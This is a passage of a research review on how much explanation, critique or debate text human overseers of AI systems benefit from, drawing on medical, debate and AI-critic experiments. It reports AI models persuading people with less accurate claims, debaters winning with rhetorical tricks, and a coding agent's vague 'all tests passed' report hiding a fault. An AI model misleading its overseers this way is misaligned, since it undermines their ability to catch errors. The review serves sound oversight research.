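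The procedure also differed between the groups. People who said they knew the answer had to give their own before they saw the AI's, while the others saw the AI's answer without giving one first. Someone who has just committed to an answer can judge the AI's by checking whether the two match, and may have little use for an explanation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of answering first.

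Familiarity was also self-reported. Participants claimed to know the answer in 18% of cases in the answer-only group but in fewer than 6% in the full-trace group, although they made the claim before seeing any explanation of that problem. With 25 people in a group, a few very confident participants could produce this difference. People also probably claim to know the answer mostly on easier problems, so the table partly compares easy problems with hard ones.

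The pattern matches what the teaching research would predict, but it is weak evidence. It is a good reason to run a larger experiment in which either everyone or no one answers first and a test measures what people know.

### Doctors with and without explanations

The "experts" in that experiment were high-school graduates who recognised a problem. Most studies of professionals come from medicine, and most of them compare some explanation with none, so they provide little evidence about how much detail to show.

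In the review by Jackson and colleagues, 13 studies measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. The review also compared how much experts and non-experts benefited from AI help in general. Nine studies found similar benefits, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts did. We can't tell from these counts whether experts benefit less from explanations, because non-experts may gain more simply from seeing the AI's diagnosis. One study in the review examined explanations and expertise together. It found that when the AI was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, which is the reverse of what the teaching research would suggest.

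A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found almost no link between experience and how much explanations helped. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images with an AI's diagnosis, then did so again with an added explanation that named and marked the features behind that diagnosis. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The correlation between years of experience and improvement was −0.08, though with 61 dermatologists in that analysis, the true correlation could be as low as about −0.3. Everyone saw the explanations second, so part of the improvement could come from looking at the images twice.

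The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when there was an explanation (an average of 16.7, compared with 14.2, in cases where they agreed with the AI). The explanations therefore took some extra visual work, but the average dermatologist still did better.

Explanations added less for the 35 neurosurgeons in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Their accuracy in reading brain scans was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a highlighted image. The gain from adding the image was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) found that both lung cancer experts and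 other physicians made better predictions with an AI tool that provided explanations, but that improvement alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

Medical expertise doesn't reliably protect people from misleading supporting material. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the passages it cited. Twenty of the physicians had practised for at least ten years after their residency. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, but in some cases the AI was wrong when the physician had been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

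The citations may not have caused the whole drop from 92% to 35%, since there was no group without citations to compare against. The physicians themselves also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and those who already doubted their own diagnosis may have read the passages more generously. Still, 15 physicians switched from a right verdict to a wrong one after reading the evidence and judging it supportive, so reading it was not enough to expose the error.

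### Experiments that varied the amount

The best evidence on how much text to show professionals comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different formats.

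| | Average length | GPT-4 was right | Gain over working without AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was right.)

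The content of the added text apparently mattered much more than its length. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often with the list as with the reasoning, though the two were about equally long. The reasoning was three times as long as the plain diagnosis but didn't make them more likely to follow a wrong one.

More text also didn't seem to harm the radiologists who knew most. Specialists judging cases from their own field gained 13.0 points over working without AI when they saw the reasoning, and 7.9 when they saw the plain diagnosis. General radiologists also did best when they saw the reasoning.

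The study is fairly good evidence that 190 words of reasoning do not cause experts large harm, but it does not rule out a small harm. The overall advantage of reasoning over the plain diagnosis was 7.2 points, with a margin of error of about ±7. Comparing that advantage between two equal halves of the sample would double the margin to about ±14 points. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

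Dermatologists may have benefited from seeing fewer explanations. In an earlier experiment by the melanoma study's team, the AI displayed every explanation, including low-confidence ones, and the improvement was not significant. The later version showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the extra explanations had confused people. But the later AI was also more accurate, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of showing fewer explanations.

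An older experiment did find that explanations slowed experts down. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), 30 people built a house in the video game Minecraft with an AI teammate that gathered materials. Players saw no explanation of what the teammate was doing, a short phrase, or a full decision tree that showed how it chose its next action. Novices built fastest with the short phrase. Experts built more slowly with explanations than without, and they were slower when the display covered all of the teammate's decision-making than when it covered only part.

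The result for experts matches the expertise reversal effect, but the result for novices fits only partly, because they did not benefit from the most detailed version. The groups were also small, with 17 experts and 13 novices, and the researchers divided the players afterwards according to how quickly they had built the house alone. In a follow-up, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), scores were lower with explanations than without (114 against 125), but the difference was not significant.

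More importantly, the players were racing to finish a house while the explanation changed on the screen. Reading it took time from building, and they never had to decide whether the teammate was wrong. For an overseer who has to give a verdict, reading the explanation is part of the job, so the same amount of reading should do less harm. The experiment is more relevant to someone who supervises an agent while busy with other work.

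### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, separates knowledge of AI from knowledge of the subject. A junior programmer who uses coding agents every day may know a lot about AI but little about refund rules, while the opposite may be true of an experienced accountant. The survey cites a study in which people new to AI benefited less from explanations than experts did, but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. This is the reverse of the teaching pattern, which concerns knowledge of the subject rather than of AI.

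People with AI experience may be misled by different kinds of explanations than people without it, but they can still be misled easily. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Among people without AI experience who read text explanations, 76.7% switched to the AI's suggestion when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% switched when the AI was wrong. The text evidently persuaded them without helping them judge whether the AI was right. People with AI experience were most often misled by bar charts, switching to a wrong suggestion 59.0% of the time.

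Among clinicians, knowledge of AI has not led to better decisions either. Jackson and colleagues report that users who were more familiar with AI rated it as more useful, but in the studies they reviewed, this knowledge had no effect on performance or made it worse.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people judged claims with help from an AI, and prior familiarity with the claims made no visible difference to the results. But having come across a claim before is much weaker knowledge than being able to check it, so an experiment designed to detect an expertise effect should measure whether people could have caught the error themselves.

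## Critiques and debate transcripts

Someone who couldn't have caught an error alone may still recognise it when another person or AI points it out. If a critic tells the programmer that the refund comes out wrong for a customer with a 20% discount, the programmer can check by trying one such order, without knowing how the critic found the fault. One wrong step can be hard to spot in a long explanation, but an opponent who wants the programmer to reject the fix has good reason to point it out.

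### Why an opponent adds information

A one-sided case is weak evidence because a capable adviser can make one for almost any answer. Suppose a hypothetical AI is right half the time and can write a convincing case for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. An answer with a convincing case would then be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.70) = 56% likely to be right. If longer explanations raised the two figures to 98% and 90%, more people would believe the AI, but an answer with a convincing case would be only 52% likely to be right.

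If an opponent can show an apparent fault in 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the AI's case is convincing and withstands the opponent for 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of right answers and 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of wrong ones. An answer that gets through is now 74% likely to be right. The whole gain comes from the opponent discrediting wrong answers more often than right ones. If the two rates were equal, the judge would have more to read, but an answer that got through would be no more likely to be right than it was without the opponent.

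In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. Their argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

The original proposal was also stricter than the experiments that followed, because the judge had to assess only one part of the argument. Suppose the case for the refund fix has 1,000 steps, arranged as ten claims with ten sub-claims each and ten steps under every sub-claim. The opponent disputes one claim, then one of its sub-claims, then one step, and the judge checks only that step. A case with a million steps would take six rounds instead of three, so the transcript can stay short even when the full argument is very long.

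Debate requires an opponent who can find the fault in an argument. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains an error that neither side can locate, and errors are harder to locate in a long, tangled argument.

### Critiques and false alarms

A critique is the simplest kind of opposition because one side attacks and nobody has to answer. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

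Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also described bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and fewer of the problems they reported were imaginary.

The researchers could also adjust how many problems the critic raised. They generated many critiques of the same code and chose between them using a score with an adjustable bonus for each problem raised. A larger bonus favored more detailed critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones.

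The table shows what this could mean for 1,000 refund fixes, again with invented numbers. The cautious critic objects to 60% of broken fixes and 5% of working ones. The thorough critic objects to 80% of broken fixes and 20% of working ones.

| | Cautious critic | Thorough critic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixes broken: real faults caught | 60 | 80 |
| 100 fixes broken: false alarms | 45 | 180 |
| 20 fixes broken: real faults caught | 12 | 16 |
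| 20 fixes broken: false alarms | 49 | 196 |

If a programmer needs five minutes to settle each objection, the thorough critic adds 775 minutes of work when 100 fixes are broken. It catches 20 more of the broken fixes, so each extra catch takes about 39 minutes. When only 20 fixes are broken, each extra catch takes about 189 minutes. A team should therefore prefer a critic that raises fewer objections as its coding agent improves, unless a missed fault is very expensive.

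When 100 fixes are broken, the thorough critic does about as well as the program in *When the Chain Breaks* that marked suspected errors in reasoning traces, so its poor performance is realistic.

False alarms do more harm when time is short. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers had ten minutes per court case to decide whether it met each of several legal requirements, and one group also saw an AI's recommendations and citations. Any requirement a reviewer hadn't finished checking when time ran out counted as satisfied. Under a rule like this, a reviewer who spends five minutes on a false alarm can run out of time to catch a real fault, which then passes.

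The calculation also assumes that the programmer can tell a real fault from an imaginary one. If they can't, they may reject a working fix because the objection sounds plausible. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) suggests addressing this by letting someone criticise the critique, which turns it into a debate.

### How a debate works

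The version that Khan and colleagues used is typical:

1. The researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a debater.
2. Both debaters write an opening argument at the same time, without seeing the other's.
3. In the second and third rounds, each debater reads what the other has written, attacks it and defends their own side. No argument may exceed 150 words.
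4. Debaters can quote the source, and software marks each quotation that matches it exactly.
5. The judge reads the transcript, chooses an answer and states how confident they are.

In some versions the judge can also ask questions between rounds.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned one of the two answers. The assigned answer is right half of the time, and the judge asks the consultant questions to find out whether it is. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words per argument so that the judge would read about as much as in a debate.

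Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a model learns to defend whatever answer it has given. But most models answer correctly more than half of the time and aren't trying to deceive anyone. An experiment in which debate beats consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate also beats an unexplained answer from a fairly honest model.

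### Judges with and without the source

The first experiments found no benefit. They used difficult questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge, about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers and pick short supporting quotations. Then 194 people had 90 seconds to choose between two answers with the story in front of them.

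The quotations helped people answer correctly, but adding arguments did not help further. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, people were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the story and quotations, and 72% with the story, quotations and arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so none of them had pointed out another's mistakes. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without any arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. None of these differences was significant.

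Michael and colleagues then tested judges who could not read the story, except for short quotations that the debaters revealed. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read all of it. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They also saw less of the story in debates, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

The researchers suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with quotations. They didn't run all the conditions during the same months or with the same people, so these differences may have affected the comparison.

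When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy (78% versus 80%). GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. Their 21 human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

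In a separate test, AI judges did better when they saw only quotations than when they also saw the arguments around them. The arguments gave the debater on the wrong side a chance to explain away the evidence. Parrish and colleagues likewise found that quotations helped but arguments didn't.

The judge's access to the source probably explains much of the difference between these studies. When judges can search the story themselves, reading arguments takes time away from reading the story. When they can't, they learn about it only through the debaters. A programmer who can open the code and run a test order is closer to the first situation, so the 88% figure may be a poor guide to how much a debate would help them. It is more relevant to someone who has to judge a summary of 10,000 documents they will never read.

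### Debates on contested and unfamiliar subjects

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with scientific sources to cite.

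| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% right | 70.1% right |
| Consultancy | 61.4% right | 60.0% right |

In the consultancy sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.67 and a c of −0.66, and the negative c means that judges were too ready to agree. Even with a neutral threshold, that d′ would have produced an accuracy of only about 63%. So most of debate's ten-point advantage seems to come from judges telling right answers from wrong ones more accurately, and only a small part from their being less willing to accept what they read.

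Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics, and the 5-point advantage was not significant. Much of the 15-point advantage came from consultants talking people out of right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

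The case for debate over consultancy is weaker here than those changes suggest. Judging from the percentages, one group had 92 judges and the other had 80, so the final gap of 9 points has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers is far below the 88% that judges reached when debaters could quote a text.

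Carro and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate consistently beat answering directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

### Whether longer debates help

The experiments differed a lot in how much text they gave the judge.

| | Rounds | Length | Judge's view of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, first experiment | 1 | Up to 500 characters per argument, plus quotations | Whole story for 90 seconds |
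| Parrish and colleagues, second experiment | 2 | The same arguments, plus counter-arguments | Whole story, 5 minutes per judgement |
| Michael and colleagues | Judge decided (average 2.7) | Up to 750 characters per turn | Verified quotations |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 | Up to 900 words in total | Verified quotations |
| Rahman and colleagues | 3 | About 11 minutes per session | Debaters' citations |
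| Carro and colleagues | 3 | Up to 600 words in total | None |

Comparing the rows can't show which length is best, because the questions, debaters and access to the source also differed. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues varied the length or the number of rounds in their human debates. Their results show that debates of this size can help, but not whether debates half or twice as long would have been better.

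Michael and colleagues came closest to putting a price on extra text. Their judges reported a probability for each answer and earned a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. Under this rule, another round that moves a well-calibrated judge from 80% to 90% confidence is worth about 0.25 and costs 0.05. Going from 95% to 96% is worth only 0.04, so the judge should stop.

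On average, a round of human debate gave judges information worth 0.09 on this scale, more than the 0.05 penalty for each round, while a round of consultancy gave them only 0.01. Judges in consultancies ended with an average score of −1.24, lower than if they had guessed immediately. Judges in debates averaged −0.89. The researchers chose the size of the penalty, and a busy overseer might set a much higher one for another page of argument.

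Judges sometimes stopped too early. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, they changed their minds and stopped immediately. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, which seems sensible because a one-sided explanation lacks a rebuttal.

In a preliminary trial with 32 questions, Khan and colleagues gave human judges some arguments of 80 to 110 words and others of 300 to 350. Across all their trials and the main experiment, judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read without taking part, so tripling the length probably made no large difference. The trial was too small to rule out a modest one.

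Of 16 judges who answered a survey, 9 said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 7 wanted more than three rounds.

Most evidence on the number of rounds comes from AI judges, and it favours short debates. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges did best after one or two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were as accurate with one round as with two.

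The same paper tested giving a judge a separate one-sided case for each answer, with no rebuttals. On easier questions, accuracy was 82.2%, almost the same as with debate (82.5%) and well above a single consultancy (73.5%). On harder questions, it was 62.0% with the separate cases, 65.7% with debate and 56.7% with a single consultancy. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides, and the exchange between them added at most a few points on hard questions.

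If people respond as AI judges do, an overseer could get much of the value of a debate from two short statements, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. But AI judges may be worse than people at following a rebuttal, so this needs testing with human judges.

Carro and colleagues also had people discuss a debate in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading it. The participants' accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

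### When the fuller argument wins

A judge may simply reward whichever side says more. People already use length as a cue when they read a single explanation, and in a debate this could lead the two sides to compete by piling on claims.

Research on political persuasion suggests that messages with more claims are more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to change the political opinions of almost 77,000 people in Britain. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement on a 100-point scale.

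The claims also became less accurate. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Someone checking every claim would have faced nine or ten inaccurate ones instead of about two.

Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people.

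*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and directly varied how much text the AI wrote. The AI changed people's minds more, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Because they limited length and speed together, the effect of length alone could be smaller.

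Both studies measured opinions on policy questions, which have no right answer, and nobody argued the other side. They show how much a more detailed argument can sway people, which is the danger in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, whereas in a debate the opponent can argue in just as much detail.

Khan and colleagues made AI debaters and consultants more or less persuasive and measured how often an AI judge got the answer right. The judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. Both debaters improved, but the one with the right answer improved more, apparently because the story they were debating contained better quotations for that side.

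That result depends on several favourable conditions. Both debaters had the same word limit, and software verified their quotations. The researchers imposed the limit because the AI judges otherwise preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse. They also warn that if quotations were not verified, a debater could invent a whole alternative story.

Human judges in a debate may respond to length too. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made people about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average, so length was not a useful clue to which answer was right.

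In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway people who judge AI debates. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each read one debate and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a trick: wordiness, jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early claim that it kept repeating. Together, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

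Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the margin of error ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The wordy version also added a supporting reason, so it wasn't pure padding. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary wordiness may well matter less.

Judges in this study were right only about half the time, which suggests that they learned little from the debates about who was guilty. They were right more often when the side with the true culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the order of speaking. But there were only four stories, and the true side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may just have been easier.

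People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. The researchers didn't assign anyone to look for physical evidence, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier results on quotations. An organisation that uses debate could limit both sides to the same number of words and require each to name something the judge can check.

### Judges who know more

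None of these experiments compared experts with novices while varying how much debate they read. The closest comparison used AI judges of different ability. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5, became clearly less accurate when debates went beyond the second round, while the stronger GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate. The expertise reversal effect would predict the opposite. But the models differed in general ability, and neither knew the story, so this comparison is only weak evidence about expertise.

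Studies with people measured confidence instead. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who were least sure of their first answer reached 77% accuracy with debate and 56% with consultancy. The gap was smaller among those who were very sure (71% and 63%). Carro and colleagues also found gains about four points larger among less confident judges, but the difference was not significant.

Confidence protects people from a one-sided case when they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims with equal success when people were unsure, but had less success arguing for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth. However, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so an organisation can't identify its experts by asking people how confident they are.

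Knowledge of the subject may also make people a little less responsive to quantity. In the comparison with champion debaters and other people, the AI's advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This suggests that a long one-sided case is riskier for novices, and perhaps that they benefit more when an opponent answers it.

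## Fitting the detail to the overseer

If novices and experts need different amounts of detail, a company could show them different amounts. It would then have to decide who sees what, based on what it knows or can find out about each person. The table lists four ways to make that decision.

| Approach | What it needs to know | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions by role | Job title or stated experience | A short version for experts, a fuller one for novices |
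| Layers on request | Nothing, because the overseer chooses | A short answer, with more behind a button |
| Guidance withdrawn over time | How skilled the overseer is now | Full guidance at first, then less |
| Learning from past errors | How the overseer did on cases with known answers | Whichever kind of support seems likely to prevent more errors |

### One fix at two levels of detail

Suppose the shop's rule is to split a discount between items in proportion to their prices, but the coding agent has split it equally. The table shows two reports on the agent's fix, a short one for programmers who know the rule and a fuller one for those who don't.

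| | Short version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The code splits the discount equally between the items. | The same sentence, with the lines of code that do it |
| Shop's rule | Left out | "Items share a discount in proportion to their prices," copied from the shop's policy |
| Test | Four £10 mugs, £8 off, one returned. Refund £8, as expected. | The same test with its steps: each mug carries £2 of the discount, and £10 − £2 = £8 |
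| Not tested | Orders with items at different prices | The same gap, with an order to try: a £30 kettle and a £10 mug, £8 off, mug returned |

The test passed because equal shares and proportional shares are the same when every item costs the same. With the kettle and the mug, the mug's proportional share of the discount is £2, so the refund should be £8, but the code takes off £4 and refunds £6. A programmer who knows the rule can spot the fault from the word "equally" in the short version, but a newcomer needs to see the rule, and probably the example too.

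The short version works only because it keeps the method and the untested case. If it said "Refunds now take discounts into account, and all tests passed", knowing the rule wouldn't help anyone find the fault. So it makes sense to cut definitions and background before assumptions and untested cases. The overseer should also get the rule from the shop's own policy, since an agent that misunderstood the rule would probably describe it wrongly.

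### Versions by role

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested two fixed explanation styles in an assistant for a company's data-management software. Novices got step-by-step explanations with little jargon, and experts got short, technical ones. Thirteen users answered two sets of eight certification questions, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary version, with ten minutes for each set. The table shows their scores on the questions where they consulted the assistant.

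| | Ordinary assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Five novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Four intermediate users | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Four experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

The trial is far too small to show whether adapting the answers helped. Five novices could answer at most 40 questions with each assistant, so their gain amounts to about three answers.

Novices' preferences also seemed to depend on how much time they had, which a system can't infer from a job title. During the exam, participants found the adapted assistant more mentally demanding. Li and colleagues think this may be because its answers to novices were longer and slower to arrive. When four of the novices later compared answers without a time limit, they found the adapted ones more helpful in 79% of comparisons.

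It also can't show what a person knows about a particular question. The same user might know one part of the software well and another hardly at all, so Li and colleagues set a separate level for each area. But they based these levels on people's roles and experience, and two people in the same role can know different things. In the experiment with university entrance problems, the same student could know one answer immediately and have no idea how to solve the next problem.

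Experienced people may also be more likely to reject correct advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students correctly, with advice and explanations from GPT-4. Those who had never tutored followed the advice more consistently, which made them more accurate, while experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. A shorter explanation might save experienced tutors time, but it would not obviously make them override correct advice less often.

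The company could ask people how much they know, but people often misjudge this. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Such people might choose the expert version and miss the explanation that would have corrected them.

Guessing someone's knowledge from how they write can fail too. In the software company's earlier records, experts wrote longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users did. But in the exam, novices often copied the exam's wording, so their questions to the assistant were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon. A system that relied on length and jargon would have given the novices the short, technical answers.

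### Layers that open on request

Putting extra detail behind a button avoids having to estimate how much each person knows. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this with 68 people who judged an AI's answers to factual questions. One group saw the AI's reasoning with the answer, one saw it after a short delay, and one had to press a button to see it. The researchers also varied whether the reasoning contained an error and whether it ended with a statement of confidence or doubt.

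| | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Reasoning shown at once | 89% |
| Reasoning shown after a delay | 95% |
| Reasoning on request | 88% |
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Faulty reasoning | 86% |
| "I am confident" or similar | 96% |
| No statement of certainty | 91% |
| "I am not fully sure" or similar | 84% |

The way the reasoning appeared did not significantly affect acceptance, confidence or trust, but the reasoning's correctness and the statement of certainty did. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the difference between showing reasoning at once and on request has a margin of error of about ±10 points, and a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Correctness and certainty were easier to study because every participant saw all the versions.

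The researchers changed the reasoning but not the answers. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, even when its reasoning placed the city in California. Someone who rejected that answer because of the faulty reasoning made a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that people notice and react to some errors in reasoning, but not that doing so helps them reject wrong answers.

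It also tested only showing or hiding detail, not presenting it in several layers. Some participants asked for a summary first, with the full version available, and Sun and colleagues recommend testing such designs.

A more basic problem is that the people who need the extra detail may not open it. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that people with a low need for cognition (a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) were unlikely to ask for AI help when they had to request it. Need for cognition doesn't measure knowledge, but novices may also leave a layer closed because they don't realize they need it. In the refund example, a newcomer who reads that the code splits the discount equally may find this sensible and see no need to read the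 shop's rule.

For this reason, it seems safer to show the fuller version by default when a mistake would be serious, and let people who know the rule close it. Experts then have to click once to close it, but showing the shorter version first would rely on novices to notice what they don't know.

### Answering before seeing the AI's reasoning

Another option is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which changes how they use an explanation of any length. In an early test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) had 199 people look at photos of meals, pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

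Three designs were meant to make people think harder. In one, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise it. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they pressed a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The table compares these designs with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | Shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
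|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The designs clearly reduced overreliance but didn't remove it. People who had no AI still did better on the cases the AI got wrong, picking the right ingredient in 49% of them. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%), which cancelled most of the gain. With a more accurate AI, the same designs could lower overall accuracy.

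The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than simply waiting.

People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, the share who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the others. The smaller rise was not significant. But both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, with gains of 21 and 17 points, so the evidence that one group benefited more is fairly weak.

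People found these designs more complex, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less than designs that showed the suggestion immediately. The clearer pattern was that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

Answering first may not suit everyone equally. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout the experiment, and suggests that people who overrely may use different kinds of AI help differently from others.

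### Withdrawing guidance as skill grows

A system that gradually withdraws guidance needs a running estimate of what the person knows. Tutoring software often uses Bayesian knowledge tracing, which updates the probability that a student knows a rule each time they try to use it. Suppose this probability is L, a student who doesn't know the rule guesses right with probability g, and one who does know it slips up with probability s. After a right answer,

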